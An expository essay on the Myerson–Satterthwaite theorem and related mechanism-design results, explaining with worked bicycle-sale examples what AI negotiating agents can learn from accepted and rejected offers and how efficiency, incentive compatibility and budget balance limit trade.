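# Learning a counterpart's reservation value from accepted and rejected offers: what the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies for AI negotiators

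## The trading problem and the four requirements

Bilateral trade is the sale of a single item by its owner to one possible buyer, where each privately knows the worst price they would accept. Suppose an AI agent offers a used bicycle to one person at $65 and hears only yes or no. The agent learns from a yes that the buyer would pay at least $65, and from an honest no that the price was too high, but not by how much. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when these limits are private, no voluntary, unsubsidised way of trading completes every worthwhile trade.

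AI agents already make such sales. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at the company's San Francisco office, agents running on its Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once trading began. The company ran four parallel versions of the market, so the same item could sell more than once. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when the stronger of two Claude models handled the sale and for $38 when the weaker one did, with the same buyer both times. These agents haggled in ordinary language, giving reasons and making counter-offers. An agent that receives only yes or no is therefore a simplification, but it keeps the part of a negotiation that binds the parties.

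### Reservation values and gains from trade

A seller's reservation value, s, is the lowest price the seller would accept, and a buyer's, b, is the highest price the buyer would pay. If the agents in the bike sale kept within the limits of the people they acted for, then s was at most $38 and b was at least $65, so the bike was worth at least $27 more to the buyer than to the seller, whichever model did the selling.

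That difference, b − s, is the gains from trade. The price only determines how the buyer and seller divide it, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) shows with the sale of a piano. If the piano is worth x to Erika, who owns it, and y to Peter, a sale at price p leaves Erika better off by p − x and Peter by y − p. Together they gain y − x, whatever the price. If there is no sale, the gains are zero.

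Trade is efficient when the item changes hands whenever b exceeds s, and only then. Suppose the bike is worth $40 to its owner and $70 to the other party. Efficiency requires a sale, at any price from $40 to $70. At $80 the buyer refuses, and the parties lose $30 in gains without learning that those gains were available. Efficiency doesn't depend on how the price divides the gains, so a sale at $41 is as efficient as one at $69.

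### Honesty, participation and money

Efficient trade would be easy to arrange if the buyer and seller truthfully said what the item was worth to them. Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a small example of why they may not. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each party's two possible values are equally likely, and the seller's value is independent of the buyer's. Each party confidentially reports a value to a mediator. Under the first plan in the table, the mediator recommends a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, at a price halfway between the two.

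| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Split the difference | Amended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | sale at $50 | sale at $50 |
| $0 | $20 | sale at $10 | sale at $20, with probability 5/6 |
| $80 | $100 | sale at $90 | sale at $80, with probability 5/6 |
| $80 | $20 | no sale | no sale |

If the object is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer is honest, a truthful seller gets $10 or $50 with equal probability, an average of $30. A seller who claims the object is worth $80 loses the sale if the buyer values it at $20 but otherwise gets $90, an average of $45. Because the seller does better by lying, the plan fails the requirement of incentive compatibility, which is that answering honestly must be each party's best choice.

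The amended plan passes because a seller now averages $33.33 whether she lies or tells the truth, so she has no reason to lie. The plan pays the honest seller more in the second row, and it makes the lie riskier because the mediator now calls off one sale in six when a seller reports $80. The drawback is some lost trade. Among plans that treat the two sides alike, Myerson finds that 5/6 is the highest probability of sale in those two rows that keeps both sides honest and willing to take part.

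Honesty is the seller's best choice here only because the seller does not know what the buyer has reported. If the seller learned that the buyer had reported $100, the truth would bring $50 and the lie would bring five-sixths of $80, or about $67. Economists call a procedure Bayesian incentive compatible when honesty is best on average for each party, given its beliefs about the other and assuming the other is honest too. The stricter, dominant-strategy version requires honesty to be best whatever the other party does. A fixed price of $50 that neither side can influence meets this requirement in a single sale, because a false answer can only cause a losing trade or prevent a profitable one.

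Individual rationality, the requirement that nobody does worse by taking part than by walking away, also has a weaker and a stronger form. Myerson and Satterthwaite use the weaker form, which applies at the interim stage, when each party knows its own value but not the other's. Suppose a seller values a bike at $40, and a procedure pays $60 for it half the time and $30 the other half. The procedure passes the interim test because the average payment is $45. It fails the stronger, ex post test, which applies once everything is known, because half the time the seller gives up a $40 bike for $30. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, report a result by the economist Gresik that, under standard conditions, the stricter test leaves the best attainable trading rules unchanged.

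Budget balance means that no outsider subsidizes the trade. Suppose instead that the buyer of the bike pays the seller's value, $40, and the seller receives the buyer's value, $70. Each gains the full $30 that the trade creates. Neither can improve their own price by misreporting, so both tell the truth and every worthwhile trade goes through. But an outsider has to supply the $30 difference at every such sale.

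*Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (2025) distinguishes three budget conditions for an intermediary that pays sellers and collects from buyers. Strong budget balance requires that the intermediary neither gain nor lose money in any round. Weak budget balance allows it to keep a surplus but not to run a loss in any round. Global budget balance requires only that its total over all rounds is not negative, so it may lose $5 on one sale if it has made $5 on another. The first two conditions apply to each trade separately, so a surplus from an easy sale cannot cover a loss on a difficult one.

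### Why the list of possible procedures is short

People can bargain by exchanging sealed bids, haggling for a week, or making a long series of take-it-or-leave-it offers. The revelation principle makes it possible to prove claims about all bargaining procedures at once. In an equilibrium of a procedure, each party's strategy is the best it can choose given the other's. For any such equilibrium, there is a direct procedure, in which the parties only report their values, that produces the same outcomes and makes honesty optimal.

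A seller's agent might offer the bike at $60 today and, if the buyer refuses, at $45 tomorrow, with an even chance that the bike will be gone by then. A buyer who values it at $70 would gain $10 by accepting now. Waiting gives half a chance of gaining $25, which is worth $12.50, so this buyer refuses a price that he or she would have been willing to pay. Buyers with values above $75 accept at once, those between $45 and $75 wait, and those below $45 never buy. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining* describe the same motive, explaining that a party may refuse an acceptable offer in the hope that the other side will draw the wrong conclusion and make a better one.

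A form on which the buyer writes a value can replace the two offers. A buyer who writes more than $75 gets the bike today for $60. One who writes between $45 and $75 gets a half chance of buying it tomorrow for $45, and one who writes less gets nothing. The $70 buyer who fills in the form truthfully has the same expected gain as before, $12.50. Writing $80 would bring the $10 gain that this buyer has already turned down. As Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself", because the form makes the buyer's strategic refusals automatically and a false entry could only select an option that the buyer rejected in the original game.

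The argument also holds for more than two offers and when both sides have secrets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, traces the first version to work by Gibbard in 1973 and notes that the most general version, Myerson's, covers procedures with many stages. A sale next month is worth less than a sale now, so Ausubel and colleagues treat delay as a lower probability of trade. If both parties discount the future at rate r, a certain sale after time t is worth as much to them as an immediate sale with probability e^(−rt). Any limit on what direct procedures can achieve therefore also applies to any sequence of offers, however long it is and however cleverly an AI agent chooses the offers.

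*Efficient Sequential Bargaining* shows that a sequence of yes-or-no offers from one side alone can do almost as well as the best direct procedure. This result holds under a condition on how the values are distributed, when the aim puts nearly all the weight on one party's gains.

The principle applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. It covers only parties who play an equilibrium, which excludes people or models who answer carelessly or more frankly than is in their interest. It also assumes that whoever collects the reports will use them only as the rules prescribe. An opponent's agent is under no such constraint, so if a party tells it their true value, it can name exactly that value as its next price.

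### Whom the agent serves, and how often it trades

An agent that sells the bike for its owner knows s but not b. It tries to get a high price, and efficient trade is at most a by-product. A buyer's agent knows b but not s, and tries to get a low price. Each agent faces one counterpart with one hidden value, and learns from each offer only whether the counterpart accepts it.

An intermediary serves neither side and knows neither value. The broker in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model may add money to a trade or take money out of it but never owns the item. *Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ride-hailing platforms, where drivers sell, riders buy, and the platform designs the mechanism that brings them together. An intermediary may try to maximize the gains from trade or its own profit, which is the difference between what the buyer pays and what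 the seller receives. These aims can conflict because a wider margin between the prices increases the profit on each sale but reduces the number of sales.

What the intermediary can learn depends on the feedback it gets from each offer. *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (Cosson, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) separates two cases. Suppose the intermediary offers the seller $50 and asks the buyer for $55, and no sale results. With two-bit feedback, it sees each side's answer, so it knows whether the seller wanted more, the buyer wanted to pay less, or both. With one-bit feedback, it sees only that the sale failed and cannot tell whether the seller, the buyer or both refused. It could test one side's price by offering the other side a price it is sure to accept, but that may mean paying the seller more than the buyer pays, which a strict budget forbids.

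The number of meetings matters as much as the agent's role. In a single sale, the counterpart's answer ends the negotiation, so the agent can't use what it learns. When the agent meets a new person each round, as on a ride-hailing platform, it can learn how values are distributed across the population, but never the current counterpart's value. Researchers measure the agent's losses while learning as regret, the total shortfall against a stated benchmark. When the same counterpart returns, the agent can use earlier answers to set the next price. A counterpart who foresees this has a reason to refuse prices that a one-time counterpart would accept.

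### Two values between 0 and 1

We can compare all these cases using one standard example, in which s and b are independent and uniformly distributed on [0,1]. Every number in that range is equally likely, and knowing one value doesn't help predict the other. In money terms, 1 can stand for $100.

Each pair of values is a point in a square, with s along the bottom and b up the side. Trade is worthwhile above the diagonal, where b exceeds s, and that is half of the square. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that in this half the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by 1/3 on average. Fully efficient trade therefore yields expected gains of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about $16.67 per meeting on the money scale. The direct calculation agrees:

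∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵇ (b − s) ds db = ∫₀¹ b²/2 db = 1/6.

A procedure's score is its expected gains divided by 1/6. A rule that completed a random half of the worthwhile trades would yield 1/12 and score 50 per cent. Because the score counts gains rather than sales, a procedure that misses only trades with small gains loses little. Pairs whose values lie less than 0.1 apart make up 19 per cent of the worthwhile trades but account for under 3 per cent of the gains.

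Even a very capable negotiator may miss worthwhile trades. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), bargaining between parties with private information fails because each side can gain by holding out, and more capable AI does not by itself remove that incentive. How much of the 1/6 can an agent secure when it sees only acceptances and refusals, and how far can learning, a budget spread over many trades, or a long relationship with one counterpart raise that share?

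## What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem proves and what it assumes

Without outside money, no agent can secure the whole 1/6. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies when the seller's and buyer's values are independent and drawn from overlapping intervals, with positive probability density throughout each. Under these conditions, no procedure can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible, interim individually rational and subsidy-free all at once.

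The proof shows that efficient trade always creates smaller gains than the buyer and seller must expect for honesty to be their best choice.

### Why honesty costs more than trade creates

Take one buyer who values the bike at $70 and another who values it at $71. Write U(b) for the expected gain of an honest buyer with value b, and q(b) for the chance that this buyer gets the bike. The $71 buyer could report $70. That report brings the $70 buyer's chance of getting the bike and the $70 buyer's expected payment, but the bike is worth a dollar more to the person who makes it. So U(71) must be at least U(70) + q(70), or the $71 buyer would lie. By the same reasoning U(70) must be at least U(71) − q(71). The extra dollar of value therefore raises the expected gain by an amount between q(70) and q(71), and as the step shrinks the two bounds meet:

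U′(b) = q(b).

No price appears in this equation. Once we know which pairs trade, the honesty requirement determines every buyer's expected gain up to a constant, which is the gain of the buyer with the lowest value. The same reasoning applies to sellers, except that a seller's expected gain falls as s rises, at a rate equal to the chance of selling.

Efficiency requires that the buyer get the bike whenever the seller's value is lower, which in the standard example happens with probability b for a buyer with value b. A buyer with value 0.7 ($70) must get it in 70 per cent of meetings. A buyer with value 0 can't expect a loss, so a buyer with value b must expect a gain of at least b²/2, which is $24.50 for the $70 buyer. The average of b²/2 over all buyers is 1/6. A seller with value s must likewise expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. These minimum gains add up to an average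 of 1/3 per meeting, but efficient trade creates only 1/6. An outsider has to supply the other 1/6, about $16.67 per meeting, which equals the entire average gain from trade.

The general formula follows from the same accounting. Let F₁(t) be the probability that the seller's value is below t, and F₂(t) the probability that the buyer's is. The gain b − s is the length of the stretch of prices that lie between the two values. A given price t lies in that stretch with probability F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)), so the expected gains from efficient trade are

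∫ F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) dt

over all t, a formula that McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, derives by integrating by parts.

The buyers' average gain has the same form. At t it grows at the rate F₁(t), and the growth benefits the share 1 − F₂(t) of buyers whose values are higher. For sellers, the rate is 1 − F₂(t) and the share that benefits is F₁(t). The buyers' integral runs over the buyer's range and the sellers' over the seller's range. Where the ranges overlap, both sides must receive the amount F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)), but trade creates it only once. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is therefore

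∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt,

with t running from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. This is positive whenever the ranges overlap, which proves the theorem.

The subsidized bike sale, in which the buyer and the seller each gained the full $30, gives the intuition. A party who receives the whole gain from a trade wants it exactly when it is worthwhile, but one who receives only part of the gain will risk losing trades with small gains to get a better price on the others. Both sides therefore need to receive the whole gain, but the trade produces only enough to pay one of them.

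Economists call this arrangement the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) uses it as a general test. All procedures that make honest reporting optimal and share the same trading rule give each party the same expected gain, up to a constant. It is therefore enough to take the VCG payments, subtract the largest fixed fee that everyone would still agree to pay, and check whether the budget balances. In the standard example that fee is zero, because a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 gain nothing from the procedure and would refuse to pay any fee.

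### The best outcome without a subsidy

Some worthwhile trades have to go. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a trading rule is feasible if two conditions hold. A higher-value buyer must be at least as likely to buy, and a lower-value seller at least as likely to sell. Also, the quantity

[b − (1 − F₂(b))/f₂(b)] − [s + F₁(s)/f₁(s)]

must be zero or more on average over the completed trades, where f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities. The fractions measure what each trade costs in keeping other people honest. If a $50 buyer gets the bike, for example, all buyers with higher values must receive more, because they could have claimed to be that buyer.

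With uniform values the quantity reduces to 2(b − s) − 1, so the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average across the trades that take place. Under efficient trade the average difference is only 1/3.

To raise the average while losing the least gain from trade, the procedure should drop the trades with the smallest differences. A trade with a difference of 0.4 yields a gain of 0.4 and falls 0.1 short of the required average of 1/2, while a trade with a difference of 0.1 yields a gain of 0.1 and falls 0.4 short. If trade takes place only when b − s is at least g, the average difference is g + (1 − g)/3, which equals 1/2 when g = 1/4.

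Differences of size d occur with density 1 − d, so the expected gains are

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or 84.4 per cent of 1/6. The number of trades falls much further than the gains do. A sale takes place in 28 per cent of meetings instead of 50 per cent, but the missing sales are the ones worth least.

A simple auction analyzed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed offer, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, the item changes hands at the average of the two. In equilibrium, these offers generally differ from the traders' true values. A seller with value s asks (2/3)s + 1/4, and a buyer with value b bids (2/3)b + 1/12.

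The seller's formula is the best response to buyers who follow theirs, whose bids are spread evenly from $8.33 to $75. A seller who asks a dollar more gets 50 cents more on each sale that still happens, but loses the buyers whose bids lie within that dollar. The gain is proportional to (75 − a)/2, where a is the ask, and the loss to a − s, where s is the seller's value. They are equal when a = (2/3)s + 25. The owner who values the bike at $40 asks $51.67, the buyer who values it at $70 bids $55, and the bike sells for $53.33. A buyer who values it at $60 bids $48.33, so there is no sale, although one would have created a gain of $20.

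The bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when b − s is at least 1/4, so this equilibrium achieves the 84.4 per cent. No equilibrium of any other unsubsidized, voluntary procedure does better on these values. But the auction does not guarantee that result, because if every seller asks $100 and every buyer bids $0, no bike is ever sold and nobody can gain by changing their own offer alone.

### The broker's margin

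A broker seeking profit restricts sales further. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker with full control of the channel profits most by arranging a sale only when the bracketed quantity is positive for that pair. In the standard example, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2. The broker charges the buyer s + 1/2 and pays the seller b − 1/2. If the seller values the bike at $20 and the buyer at $80, the buyer pays $70, the seller receives $30 and the broker keeps $40. The $40 owner and the $70 buyer do not trade, because their values are only $30 apart.

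Total gains come to 1/12, half of what efficient trade would create. The broker expects to take half of these gains, 1/24 or about $4.17 per meeting, and the buyer and seller expect about $2.08 each.

| Rule in the standard example | Smallest difference that leads to a sale | Meetings that end in a sale | Share of efficient gains | Outside money per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade | 0 | 50% | 100% | $16.67 paid in |
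| Best unsubsidized rule | 0.25 | 28.1% | 84.4% | none |
| Profit-maximizing broker | 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% | $4.17 taken out |

*Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) notes that the broker can set these prices only if it knows how both values are distributed. A new platform would not start with that knowledge.

The 84.4 per cent figure applies only to the uniform example. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any independent distributions, the best unsubsidized procedure secures at least half of the efficient gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case was between 31.7 and 73.6 per cent. In the examples that come close to one half, a noticeable share of sellers have the lowest possible value and a noticeable share of buyers have the highest. Trades between these two groups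 generate a surplus, which pays for trades in which only one party belongs to either group. The gains available to everyone else are lost.

In McAfee's calculations with exponentially distributed values, the lost share is largest when the seller's costs tend to be high relative to the buyer's value. There is little to gain from trade in those cases, so even a large lost share can be a small loss in absolute terms.

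### Cases outside the theorem

Each of the theorem's assumptions does some work, and dropping one can make efficient trade possible.

The assumption that values are continuously distributed is the easiest to test. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal chances. They should trade only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. A fixed price of 2 produces that sale and no other, so it is efficient even though the ranges 1 to 4 and 0 to 3 overlap. If the values can also fall anywhere within those ranges, even with very small probability, efficiency becomes impossible again. The loss may be tiny, though, because a price of 2 still captures almost all the gains from trade.

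Separate values are not enough by themselves. In Myerson's example, an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer. One worthwhile trade requires a price of at most $20 and another requires a price of at least $80, so no single price allows both.

The overlap of the ranges matters because it creates doubt about whether trade is worthwhile. If every buyer values the item at more than $100 and every seller at less, a price of $100 always works. With partial overlap the theorem applies, but the subsidy is a smaller share of the gains. Suppose the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 0.5 and 1.5. The formula gives a subsidy of about 0.27 against gains of about 0.52, so an outsider would have to supply roughly half of the gains instead of all of them.

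#### Values that move together

McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, argue that inefficiency in models like Myerson and Satterthwaite's comes from assuming that the parties' information is independent. If the buyer's value is correlated with the seller's, a procedure can use that correlation to make trade efficient. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2013), in *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design*, describe such a procedure for one buyer and one seller. Trade takes place whenever the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's. The seller receives the buyer's report as the price and so has no reason to lie. The buyer pays the same amount but must also take a bet on whether the sale goes through.

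Suppose a buyer who values the bike at $60 thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer who reports $60 gets a $12 discount if there is a sale and pays an $18 charge if there is not. This bet is fair for the $60 buyer, because 0.6 × $12 equals 0.4 × $18. A $70 buyer might want to report $60 and save $10 on the price. But if the buyer's and seller's values tend to rise together, the $70 buyer expects the seller's value to be higher, and may put the chance of a sale at $60 at only 40 per cent. The saving is then worth $4 on average and the bet loses $6, so lying leaves this buyer $2 worse off on average. An honest buyer expects to gain nothing, and the seller collects the entire gain.

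This design achieves efficient trade without a subsidy on average, but it is hardly practical. A buyer who fails to get the bike still owes $18. Whoever sets the terms must know exactly what each buyer believes about sellers. The bets also have to be larger when the correlation is weaker, and Satterthwaite and colleagues note that they grow without limit as the values approach independence. An AI intermediary that estimated a slight correlation from past sales would have to impose enormous bets on its customers based on that estimate.

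#### More traders

When several buyers and sellers trade the same kind of item, competition provides much of the incentive to report values honestly. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, designed a procedure that gives up at most one worthwhile trade, the least valuable one. Suppose three buyers value a bike at $90, $70 and $55, and three sellers value theirs at $20, $40 and $50. All three sales are worthwhile. The auction cancels the sale between the $55 buyer and the $50 seller and uses their values as prices for the others, so the two remaining buyers pay $55 and the two remaining sellers receive $50. None of these four can influence the price they face, so reporting their true values is their dominant strategy. The procedure loses $5 of the possible $105 in gains.

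With one buyer and one seller, the least valuable trade is the only one, so the auction cancels it and no trade takes place. The auction also leaves money with the auctioneer, $10 in the example. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, note that this surplus can be nearly all the gains from trade, and propose a version that leaves the auctioneer nothing.

The losses shrink quickly as a market grows. For uniformly distributed values, six traders on each side are enough to realize 99.31 per cent of the gains from trade, according to a calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite reported in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987). The traders don't need to be sophisticated either. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes an experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, restricted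 only from losing money, and came close to the efficiency of human traders. An agent may therefore gain more by bringing in a second buyer than by negotiating better with the first.

#### Shared ownership

Cramton and colleagues study partners who jointly own an asset that one of them should end up with. If they own equal shares, an efficient and voluntary procedure always exists. With two partners and uniformly distributed values, one exists as long as neither partner owns more than about 79 per cent.

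Two equal owners of a bike can each report a value, and whoever reports more buys the other's half for a third of the higher report. If the values are $70 and $40, the first partner pays $23.33 for a half-share worth $35 to that partner and $20 to the other. Before seeing the other's report, neither knows whether they will buy or sell. Exaggerating helps a seller but hurts a buyer, so the temptations to overstate and understate offset each other. The partner who benefits least has a middling value and expects to buy about as often as sell, so that partner has no reason to lie and needs no payment to be honest. A sole owner knows they can only sell, so nothing offsets the temptation to exaggerate.

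Figueroa and Skreta find that when two parties each own one of two assets, efficient trade can be possible if the assets are worth more as a pair, such as two matching loudspeakers, but not if they are substitutes. When one party owns both assets, the reverse is true.

#### Money and consent

An outside subsidy would make efficient trade possible. Letting the budget balance on average, instead of in every sale, would not, because Liu and colleagues show that the best attainable gains are the same under either condition. Letting the intermediary keep some of the money does not help either under Bayesian incentive compatibility. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) explain in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that any such procedure can be replaced by one that passes on every dollar and leaves the traders at least as well off. Under the stricter dominant-strategy requirement,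 they found that randomized procedures that keep money can make both traders far better off for some distributions, but cannot guarantee any fixed share of the efficient gains.

The parties could try to fund the subsidy themselves. In the standard example, an entry fee of $8.33 each would cover the $16.67. But a buyer who values the item at $40 expects to gain only $8 from efficient trade, so he would stay away. So would every other buyer with a value below about $41 and every seller with a value above about $59. If they had to commit before learning their own values, they would all accept, because each would expect to gain $16.67 for a fee of $8.33. The theorem therefore depends on people being free to walk away once they know what the item is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy but leave some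 participants expecting a loss.

Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, question a less visible assumption, that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whether or not they own the item. In their example, money is worth more to whoever has the good. A lottery then gives one party the good and all the money, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the money. The lottery requires no reports from either party, so there is nothing to lie about. The seller's expected utility stays the same and the buyer's rises, and no other arrangement would make both better off. In a later version of the paper, they find that two parties can trade efficiently under empirically grounded assumptions about risk aversion. The objection matters for a house or a company, but the original assumption is close enough for a used bike, whose price hardly changes what either side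 can afford.

### What this means for an agent that learns

A better algorithm does not remove the theorem's limit. Suppose a seller's agent searches for the buyer's reservation value by repeated halving, asking whether it is above $50, then $75, then $62.50. Seven honest answers would narrow a range of $100 to less than $1. But a buyer who expects the agent to charge that value gains nothing from answering honestly and will answer differently. By the revelation principle, the 84.4 per cent limit holds whatever those answers are. More rounds change only how the loss arises. McAfee, describing work by Ausubel and Deneckere, notes that a long negotiation can eventually complete every worthwhile trade, but the delay reduces the parties' gains by as much as the lost trades would have.

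Readers can use this limit to check reported results. If an agent scores above 84.4 per cent in a long run of single sales with independent uniform values, then an outsider is subsidising the trades, or a trader is taking part against their own interest or answering more honestly than their interest warrants. The limit can be higher in a repeated relationship, because future trades give the parties another reason to be honest.

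The theorem limits which trades take place, but it does not prevent an agent from learning a counterpart's value. If the seller's agent knew that the buyer would pay up to $70, either from another source or from proof the buyer chose to show, it could ask for $69.99. Every worthwhile sale would go through, though the buyer would gain almost nothing. It is hard to learn the buyer's maximum from a buyer who knows how the agent will use it.

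Negotiators may learn each other's exact values too late to trade. In the split-the-difference auction, each offer corresponds to exactly one value, for every value that has some chance of trading. If the buyer bids $48.33 and the seller asks $51.67, they don't trade, but anyone who knows the equilibrium can work out from the two offers that the buyer's value was $60 and the seller's was $40. Both sides then know that they have missed a trade worth $20. They can't solve this by agreeing to reopen the bargaining whenever it happens, because both sides would then treat their offers as opening moves and choose them differently.

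An agent can also trade efficiently while learning almost nothing. If every buyer values the item above $100 and every seller values it below $100, they will always trade at a price of $100, and the agent never finds out how much more any buyer would have paid.

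## Why a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gets an honest answer

A single final offer gives people no reason to hide their reservation values, as they do when an agent will use their answers to set a later price. Suppose an agent offers a bike at $65, the buyer can only accept or refuse, and the two will never deal with each other again. A buyer who values the bike at $70 gains $5 by accepting and nothing by refusing, while one who values it at $60 loses $5 by accepting. Neither answer can lower the price, so the first buyer does best to accept and the second to refuse. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) observe in *Optimal robust bilateral trade* that a trader who refuses a profitable price can only lose by doing so.

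The same reasoning applies when an intermediary offers both a buyer and a seller a price of $65, and the bike changes hands only if both accept. The buyer's answer matters only if the seller accepts, and in that case the buyer faces the same choice as before, so the buyer doesn't need to guess what the seller will do.

A take-it-or-leave-it offer is useful when the parties don't reason as equilibrium theory assumes. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who reason only a limited number of steps ahead about each other. If the designer can't observe how many steps each trader takes, only posted prices, possibly chosen at random, make honesty each trader's best strategy.

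The offer must be final, and the counterpart must believe that it is. The buyer willing to pay up to $70 could turn down $60 today in the hope of paying $45 tomorrow because the offer was not final.

### What the answer reveals

An honest answer reveals only whether the buyer's value is at least the price. If values are uniform between $0 and $100, either answer to a $50 offer halves the range. The buyer will usually reject a $90 offer, which rules out only the top tenth of the range.

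The most informative price is often not the most profitable one. A seller who values the bike at $40 expects to gain $5 by asking $50, since half of buyers accept, and $9 by asking $70, since three in ten accept. In a single sale, the seller has no use for the extra information from asking $50, so the agent should ask $70.

With one-bit feedback, an intermediary sees only whether a sale happens. If it posts $50 to both sides, it usually learns even less about each party, because three in four meetings end without a sale.

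### Why the price cannot depend on the answers

*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that posted prices are "essentially the only mechanisms" in which each trader has a dominant strategy, provided that the buyer's payment equals the seller's receipt in every sale and nobody ever loses by taking part. Under these conditions, a procedure that adjusts the price to what the parties report can't also keep them honest.

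Suppose a procedure without lotteries arranges a sale at $40 between a seller who values the bike at $20 and a buyer who values it at $50, and a sale at $70 between a seller who values it at $60 and a buyer who values it at $90. Now the $20 seller meets the $90 buyer. The buyer could pay $40 by claiming a value of $50, so an honest buyer must pay no more than $40. The seller could receive $70 by claiming a value of $60, so an honest seller must receive at least $70. Somebody would have to supply the missing $30. All sales must therefore take place at the same price. A sale must also take place whenever both sides strictly prefer that price to no sale, because each could otherwise obtain it by imitating someone who does trade.

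*Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric version. In any dominant-strategy procedure without lotteries, trade takes place exactly when the pair of values falls in a particular region of the square of possible values. The buyer pays the lowest value they could have had and still traded with this seller, and the seller receives the highest value they could have had and still traded with this buyer. When trade is efficient, the region is the triangle above the diagonal, so the buyer pays the seller's value, s, and the seller receives the buyer's value, b. The two payments are always equal only if the region is a rectangle with its corner on the diagonal, and that corner is the posted price.

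A lottery over whether to trade can be equivalent to a random posted price. Čopič and Ponsatí describe a procedure in which the chance of a sale equals the difference between the two reports and the price is halfway between them. A $40 seller and a $70 buyer would have a 30 per cent chance of trading at $55. A posted price chosen at random between $0 and $100 gives them the same prospects, because 30 per cent of such prices fall between $40 and $70, and those prices average $55. In the standard example, this procedure achieves half of the efficient gains. Hagerty and Rogerson's proof needed technical conditions, such as smooth payment rules or rules that change in steps. Čopič and Ponsatí proved without these conditions that every procedure meeting the three requirements gives the traders the same payoffs as some random posted price.

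The result holds only when values vary continuously. If the seller's value could only be $20 or $60 and the buyer's only $50 or $90, a procedure could use three prices. The $20 seller and $90 buyer would always trade, at $55. The $20 seller and $50 buyer would trade at $50 with probability 7/8, and the $60 seller and $90 buyer would trade at $60 with the same probability. Nobody could gain by lying about their value, even though no single price would be acceptable to both of the last two pairs.

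With continuous values, the procedure would have to pay the $20 seller only $20 in the sale to the $50 buyer. If it paid more, sellers with slightly higher values would claim to be the $20 seller. The intermediary would therefore have to keep the other $30. Babaioff and colleagues use steps of this kind to build their lotteries, in which the intermediary keeps money.

The theorem makes no assumption about how values are distributed, because a dominant strategy does not depend on beliefs. The bets that make efficient trade possible when values are correlated therefore do not get around it.

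A subsidy gets around this but invites collusion. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021, *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*) note that under the VCG mechanism, two parties can coordinate their reports to extract money from whoever pays the subsidy. If a $40 seller and a $70 buyer agreed to report $0 and $100, the buyer would get the bike for nothing and the seller would collect $100. They show that prices must be set independently of the parties' reports if such collusion is ruled out, just as they must if the budget has to balance.

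### One price in the uniform example

At a price p, the seller accepts with probability p and the buyer with probability 1 − p. Sellers who accept have an average value of p/2, and buyers who accept have an average value of (1 + p)/2, so a completed sale creates a gain of 1/2 on average, whatever the price. Expected gains are therefore

p(1 − p)/2,

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/8. That is 75 per cent of the efficient 1/6, and the buyer and seller each expect 1/16. A somewhat wrong price costs little: at 0.6 the share is still 72 per cent, though at 0.3 it falls to 63.

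A seller's agent has a different aim. If the seller's value is s, asking a brings an expected gain of (a − s)(1 − a), which is highest at

a = (1 + s)/2.

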